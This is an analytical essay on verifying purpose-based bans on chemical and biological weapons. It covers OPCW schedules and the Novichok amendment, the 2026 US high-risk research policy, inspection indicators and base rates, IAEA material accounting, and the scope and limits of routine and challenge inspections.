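Article XV of the convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to the annexes, so a new entry does not need every parliament's approval. A member state formally proposes a change, the OPCW's Director-General evaluates it, and the Executive Council recommends accepting or rejecting it. The recommendation becomes final unless a state objects within 90 days. If one does, the Conference of all members decides. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the members.

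The Novichok amendment went through all these stages. Guatemala raised the idea in April 2018, and Russia asked the Director-General to draft a change, but neither seems to have realised that a state had to propose it. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands did so that October, and Russia made five proposals of its own in November. The Council accepted the joint proposal in January 2019 and rejected the Russian package in February, largely because OPCW staff had concluded that one of its five groups of chemicals did not meet the guidelines for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second. Russia eventually dropped the disputed group, and in November 2019 the Conference adopted the joint proposal and the rest of the Russian package together by consensus.

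This was the first change to the schedules. Costanzi and Koblentz call it the first modification ever made to the treaty, but the OPCW text records additions to the Verification Annex in 1999 and 2005.

The procedure took about twenty months from formal proposal to effect, which is quick for 193 governments that were in dispute over chemical attacks at the time. It accounts for only a small part of the delay in listing Novichoks. For more than twenty years after the convention came into force, the states that knew most about these agents preferred to keep quiet, and the OPCW's scientists could not list agents without confirming them. Listing a secret chemical agent also makes its structure public, so there is sometimes a legitimate reason to wait.

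Drafters must also decide how broadly to word an entry. The joint proposal described two families of molecules so broadly that, by the estimate in Kelle, they include some 300 billion possible structures even without the more complicated variants. Russia's version covered seven. Russia complained that the broad entries would include chemicals of low toxicity. This is fair, but a narrow entry is worse because a chemist can avoid it by changing the molecule slightly. Even a broad entry cannot cover a family that its drafters have not heard of or could not agree to include.

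### Lists and consequences in biology

The biological convention has no schedules, but some countries keep national lists of dangerous germs and toxins. The American list of "select agents" includes the anthrax bacterium, the Ebola virus and botulinum toxin. It works much as the schedules do. A laboratory may hold a select agent if it registers, submits to inspection and keeps the agent secure. American law makes it a crime to hold any biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, which is the convention's own test. Holding a select agent without registration is a separate crime, and it is much easier to prove.

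For research funding, the United States has recently moved away from lists. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that gives a biological agent more dangerous properties. Research falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. It must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

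- making an agent more harmful
- defeating immunity or a vaccine
- making an agent resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The new policy names almost the same seven outcomes as a 2012 government policy, which applied them only to fifteen listed agents and toxins. The new policy drops that restriction, so it also covers a virus that nobody had thought to list. The select-agent rules stay in force alongside it.

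This test depends on what an experiment might lead to, so it is not a purpose test either. A scientist who hopes to develop a vaccine is still subject to the ban if the experiment is likely to produce a more transmissible virus, although reviewers should weigh the medical benefit against the harm. People other than the scientist can assess what the experiment might lead to, but they have to predict it. The policy counts an outcome as a potential one if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", and not if they think it technically possible but highly unlikely. Reasonable virologists will disagree about experiments that fall between the two.

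In HHS's *Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the U.S. health secretary promises that the policy will bring "clear, enforceable safeguards". It is enforceable, since scientists must certify in writing whether their work is covered, a review body may audit up to a quarter of the denials of coverage each year, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. Its clarity is more doubtful, because a researcher who could check a list of fifteen agents in a minute now has to estimate the social consequences of an experiment nobody has done. A cautious university may stop work that the policy permits. Several experts quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) fear that the policy will weaken preparations for future outbreaks. It is due to take effect in mid-November 2026, so there is no record yet of how reviewers apply it.

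### What lists are good for

A list gives companies fair notice, because they can look up a chemical before selling it. It also helps prosecutors, who can prove what was in a drum more easily than what its owner meant to do with it. Customs officers need lists most, since they have minutes to decide about a shipment and no access to the buyer's plans.

These advantages are smaller than they seem, because many entries in the schedules describe families of molecules, and a non-chemist cannot easily tell whether a substance belongs to one. In the OPCW edition of the annex, the organisation's scientific advisers warn against relying only on registry numbers, the codes chemists use to identify individual compounds, because a listed chemical can have variants with different numbers or none. Kelle suggests software that would match structures automatically, although someone would still have to build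 it and persuade governments to trust it.

The bigger danger is that a government will copy the schedules into its criminal law, leave out the general definition, and think the ban is complete. Customs officers and companies can follow such a statute, but the government may have no chemical weapons charge to bring against a man who fills a bomb with chlorine, which is not on the schedules. The schedules work well as a trigger for reporting and inspection, where an omission delays a warning, but if a criminal code relies on them alone, an omission makes the weapon legal. Kelle wanted member states to reaffirm the general purpose criterion at their 2023 review conference and to make clear that it applies beyond wars between states.

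## Why is purpose hard to verify, and what can stand in for it?

The schedules help inspectors choose which sites to visit, but once there, inspectors still have to work out what the owner intends to do. An intention leaves few physical traces until somebody acts on it. Perhaps a dozen people in a weapons programme know the whole plan, while hundreds of others run the fermenters and order the glassware believing they are making vaccine. Plans can also change after an inspection. A factory that is making only pesticide when inspectors visit in March can start making a weapons agent in April with the same staff and equipment. A careful violator will also find out what legitimate factories look like and copy them.

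### Why more evidence does not always help

Arguments about verification often conflate several problems that have different remedies. One is that evidence of intent is nearly always indirect. Inspectors see tanks, invoices and air filters and have to infer what they are for, and usually more than one explanation fits. Oversized fermenters could belong to a weapons programme or to a company that greatly overestimated its vaccine sales. Better evidence, such as internal documents or a former employee's testimony, can settle a case like this.

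No evidence can establish a government's purpose if the government has not decided on one. Many states have what specialists call latent capability, meaning that they could make weapons but have never decided to. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) cites a 1957 report in which the CIA judged that a country with a fairly large civilian atomic programme needed little further investment to start on weapons. Iraq is a harder case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) notes that it kept the necessary experts and planned to start again once sanctions ended. Neither convention forbids a government to employ people who know how to make weapons, so even a complete inspection that found no stockpile could have given little assurance about the following year.

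States that comply with the conventions also have secrets to protect. A drug company does not want a rival to see its production strains, and an army does not want an enemy to learn which germs its detectors miss. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that worries about proprietary information led the United States to reject a proposed verification method for the biological convention. Refusing an inspection is therefore weak evidence of a violation, and the remedy is to design inspections that reveal less about matters unrelated to compliance.

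Finally, when the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. A careful violator goes free if the accuser must prove a forbidden purpose, but an honest state may be unable to clear itself if the holder must prove its innocence. Neither convention specifies who bears the burden. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons, a conclusion that Coe and Vaynman describe as resting almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq was good at concealment, the agencies were not surprised to have no direct evidence. An inspection that finds nothing can never reassure anyone who reasons this way. Agreeing on a rule for the burden of proof before a dispute starts would at least limit the damage.

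### Indicators and their innocent explanations

Nobody can observe a purpose, so inspectors and intelligence analysts infer it from observable facts, called indicators. Each common indicator has an innocent explanation.

| Indicator | Why it is suspicious | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained quantities | The holder has more than its stated purpose needs | Bad bookkeeping, a cancelled order, bulk buying |
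| Filling equipment | Somebody intends to put the substance into munitions | A bottling line for pesticide or aerosols |
| Secrecy | The holder is hiding the activity | Trade secrets, fear of theft or sabotage |
| Military funding | The customer is an army | Vaccines, masks and detectors for soldiers |
| Missing commercial logic | The plant loses money and nobody closes it | Subsidies, local politics, poor management |

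Of the possible stand-ins for purpose, quantity is the closest to what the treaties require, because a surplus that nobody can justify is itself a breach. Filling equipment can be the most telling if it is built to take artillery shells, since a pesticide plant has no need to fill them. But a state might wait until shortly before a war to install it. Secrecy and military funding are weak evidence on their own because every lawful defence laboratory has both. Commercial logic is a useful guide in a market economy, but a poor one where the state owns the factories and many of them lose money anyway.

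### How often is a suspicious site guilty?

If violations are rare, an indicator that looks reliable can still be wrong about most of the sites it flags. As an invented example, suppose that a country has 1,000 dual-use sites, exactly one of which is illicit, and that an indicator flags 90 per cent of illicit sites and 5 per cent of innocent ones.

On average, it will flag 0.9 illicit sites and about 50 innocent ones (5 per cent of 999). The chance that a flagged site is illicit is 0.9 divided by 50.85, or about 1.8 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for a site chosen at random. That is a good reason to visit the 51 or so flagged sites, but a government that publicly accused all of them would falsely accuse about 50.

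If a second indicator with the same error rates also flagged the site, the chance would rise to about 24 per cent, and a third would raise it to about 85 per cent. These figures assume that the indicators' errors are independent, which they often aren't. If the innocent sites flagged for secrecy are mostly defence laboratories, military funding will flag the same sites and add almost no information. Starting with a shorter list helps more. If a defector can narrow the illicit site down to one of twenty, a single flag raises the chance to nearly half.

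These figures assume that the violator does not try to evade the indicator. If the violator copies civilian practice well enough that the indicator flags only half of illicit sites, the chance that a flagged site is illicit falls from 1.8 to 1.0 per cent. If the indicator flags only 20 per cent of illicit sites, the chance falls to 0.4 per cent. If it flags 5 per cent, the same share as for innocent sites, the chance returns to the base rate of 0.1 per cent and the indicator is worthless, although it still produces fifty false alarms.

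However, a violator that wants to pass for a vaccine company has to make some vaccine, keep its stocks within what such a company would hold, and do without a shell-filling line. That may leave it with a much weaker arsenal, so inspections can be valuable even if they never catch anyone. The benefit is probably greater for chemical weapons, which an army needs by the tonne, than for germs, because a small stock of germs can quickly become a large one.

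### What inspectors see besides weapons

More intrusive inspections would reduce both kinds of error, so it may seem odd that states with nothing to hide refuse them. Coe and Vaynman explain this with a formal model in which one state may secretly arm and another watches it. In each period the first state can spend an amount *k* on arming, which succeeds with probability λ. If it does not succeed, the other state detects the attempt with probability τ. An agreement not to arm can hold only if

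δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is the value the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, *G* is what the cheat would gain from the new weapons compared with being punished, and δ is the discount for waiting. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most the other state can threaten to withdraw, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either through monitoring or because the weapons are finished. The faster and more decisive the weapon, the better the monitoring has to be. Coe and Vaynman add that monitoring is harder when a weapon resembles civilian goods.

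Inspectors checking whether a state is arming also learn where its barracks are and how well its air defences work. The more they see, the more the inspecting state would gain by breaking the agreement and attacking. This limits how much openness the inspected state can safely offer, and if that limit is below the level needed to deter cheating, no agreement is possible. If monitoring revealed only whether a state was arming, the two sides could always agree on enough of it, however strong the temptation to cheat.

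Iraq is a clear example of how an indicator can mislead when an honest party has its own reason to trigger it. To be sure that Iraq had no forbidden weapons, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had been in charge of hiding the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office protected his life, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. He had reason to fear the inspectors, since the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

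The same trade-off appeared in the years between the world wars. Battleships took years to build in open yards where spies could count them, so the great powers limited them by treaty without inspections. Aircraft were different because a factory making civil aeroplanes could switch to bombers. France wanted inspectors for air and land forces, but Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how weak its forces were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

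Negotiators can sometimes improve the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded with a narrower scheme. At a Soviet factory that also made permitted missiles, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was banned, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

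Coe and Vaynman chose their cases, but the cases are varied, and the arms races in them account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Their model is less convincing for a ban that depends on purpose. It has no false alarms, so an honest state never looks guilty. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, but that a high rate would make agreements harder to sustain. The rate may well be high at dual-use sites. They also assume that enough access makes detection certain, which is plausible for missiles, but an inspector might watch a permitted culture grow in a laboratory all year without learning its purpose.

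### Why some technologies are easier to control

Vaynman and Volpe ask why dual-use technologies differ so much in this respect, given that almost every technology has both civilian and military uses. They classify each technology by its distinguishability and its integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one by its appearance, development, deployment, or the time it takes to convert. Verification requires closer inspection when the two versions are hard to tell apart. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is widely used, inspectors also see a lot that they did not come to inspect.

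They applied this scheme to twenty-four military technologies, some of which changed category over time, making twenty-nine cases in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, such as long-range rockets since 1970. Agreements face few obstacles. | 16 cases, such as warships. States limit inspections or rely on their own intelligence. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, such as nuclear technology. Agreements need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate. | 5 cases, such as drones and modern biotechnology. Agreements almost always fail. |

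Their best evidence comes from technologies that moved from one category to another. In 1964, talks on freezing the number of long-range missiles failed, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown much larger. The superpowers then agreed on limits without inspections. By contrast, as satellites became more capable and more common, it became hard to tell a repair craft from one built to destroy other satellites, and three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. The Soviet side even wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle.

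Coe and Vaynman credit the missile agreement to better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that the rockets had come to look different. Both probably mattered, since sharper photographs can help tell rockets apart only if they differ visibly.

The theory fits the two weapons conventions less well. Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology since 1953 in the worst category, which they call the "dead zone", and the Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement there. They count it as support for their theory because its verification is so poor. Its verification is indeed poor, but most of the world's states have joined, so the treaty should not count as full support for a theory that predicts failure. They put chemical technology in the category where agreements need intrusive inspections, on the grounds that armies have few uses for chemical weapons. Yet civilian industry uses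 chemicals everywhere, and if they had classified the technology on that basis, the Chemical Weapons Convention would be a second exception in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge this mix of few military uses and many civilian ones, and say that it led companies to press for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. They also expect artificial intelligence to fall in the dead zone, and suggest that governments should try to restrict behaviour instead of capabilities for such technologies.

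### Counting nuclear material instead

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) avoid much of the problem by counting nuclear material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounts, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities (IAEA safeguards glossary, 2022). The safeguards are meant to detect any diversion of this material to weapons.

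The method resembles stocktaking in a shop. A plant that starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 15 should have 105 left. If inspectors find only 104.6, the missing 0.4 kilograms are "material unaccounted for", which the European Nuclear Society defines as the difference between the real inventory and the books. Some difference is normal, because scales are imperfect and material sticks to pipes. Inspectors want to know whether a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, could have gone missing between two stocktakings. FDD (2017), a research institute in Washington, describes this as the basis for the agency's conclusions on diversion. The method works less well in very large plants, where even a small percentage error can exceed a significant quantity.

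Nuclear inspectors do not have to prove what happened to missing material. Under the standard safeguards agreement, they look for diversion to nuclear weapons "or for purposes unknown". Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, calls this phrase essential because inspectors are unlikely to find an actual weapon and could seldom meet a standard that required one. In his view, the agency's Board of Governors still needs evidence that diversion is more likely than not, and the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers.

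Another clause, on the burden of proof, lets the Board report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Carlson reads this as letting the Board act without a definitive finding, so a state cannot avoid being reported merely by keeping the evidence inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile fully with a test of "more likely than not", and Carlson complains that the agency has never settled what diversion and non-compliance mean. Even so, the clause gives a state a strong reason to explain itself. By 2022 the agency had reported six states for non-compliance.

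Accounts of declared material don't cover material that a state never declared. Many states have therefore accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. Where the protocol is in force, the agency can draw what Hiroshima for Peace calls a "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material has remained in peaceful activities. The work is extensive but manageable. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

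Germs and most chemicals would be hard to account for in the way plutonium is. Plutonium is scarce, few organisations own any, and the amount in a locked store stays the same. A vial of bacteria can become a tankful in days, so an exact count of the vials would prove little. Companies trade industrial chemicals in such large volumes that enough for a weapon could go missing and pass as ordinary losses. Schedule 1 chemicals come closest to plutonium in this respect, because so few people have a lawful use for them. Even perfect nuclear accounts do not remove latent capability, since a country may enrich uranium for power stations under full inspection and still be close to being able to build a bomb.

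### Scoring conduct instead of intent

A 2025 proposal for the biological convention would judge how a laboratory behaves instead of what it intends. Bijl, Cürük and Ding, in *The INTENT Framework*, suggest rating each research or production facility on four indicators:

- technical risk, such as holding dangerous agents without justification or proper containment
- executive oversight, including safety committees and supervision by senior scientists
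- negligence, such as poor records or a failure to vet staff
- transparency, including willingness to accept audits and peer review

Each rating runs from Tier 1, the best, to Tier 4, and assessors can average the four ratings to classify the facility. Tier 2 means the work is probably peaceful but the safety practices fall short. Tier 4 means there is strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence, which could justify a formal investigation. Bijl and colleagues hope governments will find a grade easier to accept than an accusation.

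The framework describes the convention's definition as "intent-based", but the definition's test is justification, which suits the framework better. The framework's best feature is its proposed benchmarks for how much of an agent a laboratory can reasonably store, which are close to the treaty's own test.

The framework's weak point is its assumption that missing safeguards can imply hostile intent. A secret weapons laboratory might have excellent containment, close supervision and carefully vetted staff, because its managers do not want to infect themselves or let anyone talk. It might score 2 for technical risk, 1 for oversight, 1 for negligence and 4 for transparency, an average of 2. A hospital laboratory in a poor country might have leaking cabinets, no safety committee and few records, but staff who are happy to show visitors around. It might score 3, 3, 4 and 2, an average of 3, so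 the framework would rate the hospital as the greater concern.

That could be the right answer for preventing accidents, but it is backwards as a guide to purpose. Averaging makes it worse, because good housekeeping can cancel out a refusal to admit auditors. Bijl and colleagues recognise part of the problem, warning that combining safety with security can make it harder to tell unintentional failures from deliberate violations, and that states with few resources may struggle to meet the standards. They also admit that the trained auditors and evaluation methods do not yet exist. They offer no trial on real facilities, so nobody knows the error rates.

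Assessors could avoid the worst result by reporting the four scores separately and asking further questions about any unexplained stock or refused audit, regardless of the other scores. But they would still miss a weapons laboratory that published some harmless research, admitted auditors to most of its rooms and kept its stocks small.

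## What does a chemical inspection establish?

OPCW inspectors can usually report that a chemical plant's activities match what its government declared and that they found no sign of the most dangerous chemicals. They can't report what the owner intends, so the Chemical Weapons Convention sets narrower questions that they can answer by examining tanks, invoices and samples.

### The questions inspectors have to answer

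The aims in the table come from the convention's Verification Annex, and the practical limits come from *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UK government guide for British firms.

| Site | What inspectors must verify | Records they check | Minimum notice | Time on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | The site makes no Schedule 1 chemicals except those declared; amounts are correct and fit the declared purpose; nobody has diverted any | Three years | 24 hours | No limit |
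| Schedule 2 | No undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals; amounts match the declaration; nobody has diverted any Schedule 2 chemicals to a banned activity | Three years | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Activities match the declaration; no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals | One year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemical plants | The same as for Schedule 3 | One year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

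The inspection aims for Schedule 1 sites come closest to the general purpose criterion, because inspectors must check that quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". The test for a state's one small-scale production facility is simpler, mainly that its total stays within a tonne. For the two lowest categories, the treaty doesn't mention diversion, although the UK government tells Schedule 3 sites to expect a check on where their chemicals went.

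If a plant makes no nerve agent and can account for its precursors, inspectors can reasonably infer that it is probably not supplying scheduled chemicals to a weapons programme. The aims of an inspection do not require them to ask whether the owner has a permitted purpose for the plant's other toxic chemicals, though the general purpose criterion covers those too.

### A visit to an ink factory

Suppose a British ink factory uses nearly 480 tonnes a year of a Schedule 2 precursor. Within 90 days of the end of each year, the British government must tell the OPCW how much of it the factory made, processed or used, and each autumn it sends a forecast for the following year. Of the 88 states that declared sites or activities for 2023, 68 met the deadline (OPCW, 2025).

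The OPCW chooses which sites to visit using an algorithm that considers the risk suggested by a site's declaration and the time since its last inspection. If it picks the ink factory, two to four inspectors fly in, or up to six if they plan to take samples. British officials meet them at the airport, check their equipment against an approved list and read their mandate, which sets out the aims of the visit.

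Factory managers have up to three hours to explain the site's history, layout and products, but normally need only one. Declarations do not describe manufacturing processes, so the inspectors arrive knowing very little. After a tour, they agree a plan with their hosts and inspect the buildings. They typically ask to see control rooms, disused plants, warehouses, waste treatment, the fire station and the first-aid room. They ask about corrosion-resistant reactors, air filters, vapour detectors and high-security fences. All of these have ordinary uses in a chemical works, but nerve agent antidotes in an ink factory's first-aid room would need an explanation.

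The inspectors then compare the declaration with the original records, such as production logs, invoices, delivery notes and waste disposal papers. They take samples only occasionally, mostly at Schedule 2 sites. Factory staff draw the samples while the inspectors watch, and the analysis takes place on site if there is a suitable laboratory. The analysis tests for scheduled chemicals, so it may miss a new agent that is not on any schedule.

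Companies can protect trade secrets through what the treaty calls managed access. They may cover equipment, log off computers, remove unrelated papers or limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. They can also offer random selective access, in which the inspectors choose, for example, one filing cabinet out of many. Because the company doesn't know which cabinet the inspectors will pick, it can't easily remove evidence from it beforehand. The UK government warns firms to use these methods sparingly, because routine use looks suspicious. A firm that hides something must still show that it complies with the treaty.

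Within 24 hours of finishing, the team writes a preliminary report. The company can correct mistakes and ask for the removal of sensitive business information before the inspectors and the government's representatives sign. The OPCW usually issues the final report about two weeks later. It can record three kinds of discrepancy:

- "Gather further information" covers small errors, such as an out-of-date address. These are common.
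- An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious, for example an undeclared plant or a badly wrong production figure. The UK government describes the number worldwide each year as relatively low.
- An "uncertainty" means that the inspectors could not do their job, because records were missing or somebody refused them enough access. These are very rare.

Inspectors can record an uncertainty without any evidence of weapons, much as the nuclear agency can report a state when it cannot rule out diversion. A company that keeps inadequate records or obstructs inspectors can also be prosecuted under British law.

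### How much could go missing?

Inspectors check for diversion by drawing up a material balance, the same kind of stocktaking that nuclear inspectors do with plutonium. The figures below, including the measurement errors, are invented.

| Item | Tonnes in the year | Assumed error (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 40 | 0.8 |
| Purchases | 500 | 2.5 |
| Used in ink | 478 | 4.8 |
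| Waste and other losses | 12 | 3.0 |
| Closing stock measured | 47 | 0.9 |

The closing stock should be 40 + 500 − 478 − 12 = 50 tonnes, so three tonnes are missing. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.8² + 2.5² + 4.8² + 3.0² + 0.9²) ≈ 6.3 tonnes

A shortfall of three tonnes is about half the normal error, so there may be nothing missing. Inspectors could avoid accusing honest factories by querying only shortfalls of more than twice the error, or 12.6 tonnes. Somebody who diverted six tonnes a year, just over one per cent of purchases, would then have about an 85 per cent chance of passing. If a tonne of precursor made a tonne of agent, six tonnes would fill about 1,800 artillery shells, using the amount per shell that American delegates used in 1971.

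Checking three years together makes a steady diversion easier to detect, because it adds up faster than random errors do. The missing amount grows to 18 tonnes while the combined error grows only to about 10.8 tonnes, so the chance of a query rises from 15 per cent to about 37 per cent. This doesn't work if the same scale is wrong in the same direction every year.

A dishonest manager has better options than relying on measurement error. He could record the six tonnes as waste, which is probably why inspectors ask for disposal records. He could also buy a consignment off the books and store it elsewhere, and the balance would show no discrepancy. If the consignment came from abroad, the exporting country's declaration might reveal it, because the OPCW also monitors international trade in scheduled chemicals. A domestic purchase would be harder to detect. Even an accurate balance accounts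 for the precursor only until it leaves the factory, so if the factory sells some of it, the balance doesn't show what the buyer intends to do with it.

Checks on ordinary organic chemical plants are much looser. Inspectors verify total production, not a full balance, and the plant declares that total only as a range. For plants making chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, one range runs from 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. A plant in that range could make several thousand tonnes more than it did the year before and still accurately declare the same range.

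### How often do inspectors come?

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The intervals below for Schedules 1 and 2 come from the experience of British sites. The UK government gives no interval for the other two categories, so those rows are rough calculations based on round figures of 400 Schedule 3 sites and 4,000 other organic chemical plants.

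| Site | Inspections in 2025 | Approximate time between visits |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 2–3 years |
| Schedule 2 | 49 | 3–4 years |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 40 years |
| Other organic chemical plants | 130 | 31 years |

If the British intervals are typical, the 2025 figures imply that about 22 to 33 Schedule 1 facilities and 150 to 200 Schedule 2 sites are open to inspection worldwide. The last two intervals are averages, and some sites will wait much less time and others much longer because of how the OPCW selects them. Even so, a violator at a Schedule 2 site can expect inspectors within a few years, while one at an ordinary organic chemical plant may never see any.

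The treaty also limits how many visits a country must accept each year to its Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites. The maximum is three plus five per cent of the number of sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 40 such sites can receive five visits a year, or one per site every eight years on average. A country with 1,000 can receive only 20, or one per site every fifty years. The limit protects large chemical industries from constant inspection, but it also means that a smaller share of sites is inspected in the countries with the most places to hide a programme.

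Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. In *Agenda Item 13* (2025), the Indian delegation urged the OPCW to return to that number. Member states approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The OPCW (2025) budget decision assigned about 33 million of the 83 million euros for 2026 to verification. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that even 210 might be impossible because of rising travel costs, worsening security and restrictions in several countries.

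### What routine inspections leave out

Routine inspectors visit only sites that a government has declared. A state with a secret weapons plant will not declare it, and the inspectors have no right to visit an undeclared building because it looks suspicious. They also miss plants below the reporting thresholds, including a factory that handles less than a tonne a year of our ink maker's precursor.

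Most research laboratories fall outside the system for the same reason, even though anyone developing a new agent would do it in a laboratory. Routine inspections do not cover unscheduled inorganic chemicals such as chlorine.

A government determined to cheat would therefore have good reason to avoid declared commercial plants. Inspections still make cheating harder, because the government has to build or adapt a separate site, then staff and supply it without leaving gaps in anyone's records. This work is a serious obstacle only if the government wants a large arsenal.

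### Challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections to cover undeclared sites. Any member state can demand one anywhere in another member state, and the accused government has no right to refuse. Only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority, which is 31 of its 41 members.

The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. They can soon start watching vehicles leave the site, but the treaty allows the state up to 108 hours after they arrive before it must let them past the perimeter. Even with the minimum notice, the state can therefore have up to five days before inspectors enter. A guilty government could empty a small laboratory in that time, though it would struggle to clear a factory or remove every chemical trace. The inspectors then have up to 84 hours inside.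 Managed access applies here too, so the state can protect military secrets, but it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means.

As of October 2025, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. This still seems to be true. The Director-General's statement in March 2026 and British statements later that year covered suspicions about Syria, Ukraine, Russia and Sudan without mentioning a challenge inspection.

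The most likely reason is that a failed challenge would be worse for the accuser than no challenge. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused government would claim that they had cleared it, even if it had moved the evidence out the week before. The accuser might also have to reveal how it knew where to look, and the accused would probably retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's military sites. If the Council thought the request abusive, it could consider making the accuser pay for the inspection.

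States also have gentler alternatives. Allegations of chemical weapons use in the Sudanese civil war led to an exchange between governments under Article IX, the convention's consultation procedure. Ukraine asked for technical assistance, and the OPCW sent three missions, which confirmed a riot control agent in samples from the battlefield. These methods suit allegations of use, where there are victims, soil samples and spent munitions to examine, but they are a poor substitute when the concern is a hidden, unused stockpile.

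The Director-General said of Sudan that the OPCW's staff had no authority to act on their own initiative and had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further work. A challenge inspection therefore needs a government willing to make an accusation, and nearly thirty years without one must make the threat less frightening. The threat probably still has some value, since a state planning a secret factory can't be sure that its enemies will never request an inspection. The OPCW and several governments, including Britain's, run practice inspections to keep the option usable.

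### Destroying declared weapons

Inspectors have had their clearest success with weapons that governments admitted to owning. Once a state has declared a shell full of nerve agent, nobody has to argue about what it is for. Inspectors can count the shells, watch them being destroyed and check that the number destroyed matches the number declared. By August 2025 they had carried out 3,518 inspections connected with chemical weapons and 4,891 in industry.

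All the declared agent is gone. Fourteen states declared 97 production facilities, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. The OPCW still inspects some of the converted plants, and visited one in Russia and one in Iraq between October 2025 and March 2026.

Japan abandoned chemical munitions in China during the Second World War, and by the end of January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared. The Director-General insists that nobody should call the destruction period over until the remaining 25,000 or so are destroyed.

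The destruction figures cover only what governments declared, and Syria's declaration, for example, was false. The figures therefore show that most owners were willing to disarm under supervision, and that inspectors can verify disarmament when the owner cooperates. They are weaker evidence that inspectors could find a stockpile that its owner wanted to keep.

### Is the system worth having?

The UK government presents routine inspection as a way for states to build confidence in each other and deter violations. Inspection can be defended on these grounds without claiming that it catches cheats. It requires companies to keep records that outsiders can check, and governments to know what their chemical industries are doing. After a few visits these practices become habits, and a sudden refusal stands out. More than 80 countries have accepted industry inspections, including many with valuable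 trade secrets, so the early fear that no industry would tolerate foreign inspectors was exaggerated.

Deterrence is harder to assess. Very few inspections end in an uncertainty, which could mean that almost everyone complies or that violators work elsewhere. The case for deterrence is strongest at Schedule 2 sites, where visits are fairly frequent and inspectors check three years of records. It is weak at the thousands of organic chemical plants, although these accounted for 65 per cent of inspections in 2025.

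The OPCW shouldn't necessarily move its inspectors back to Schedule 2 plants. Modern multipurpose plants can switch products quickly, and some organic chemical plants may be better suited to making an agent than a factory that uses a listed precursor for ink. But at a rate of one visit per plant in about thirty years, the choice of plants matters more than the number of visits. Choosing well requires information about equipment and processes, which the declarations mostly omit.

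The more basic criticism is that inspectors verify declarations, although the treaty bans weapons by purpose. A government can pass every routine inspection and still have an unlisted agent in a laboratory that nobody visits. More inspections of the same kind would not change this. The available remedies are to make better use of outside information, broaden declarations and be more willing to use challenge inspections, and governments would have to consent to all three.

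### Changes before the 2028 review

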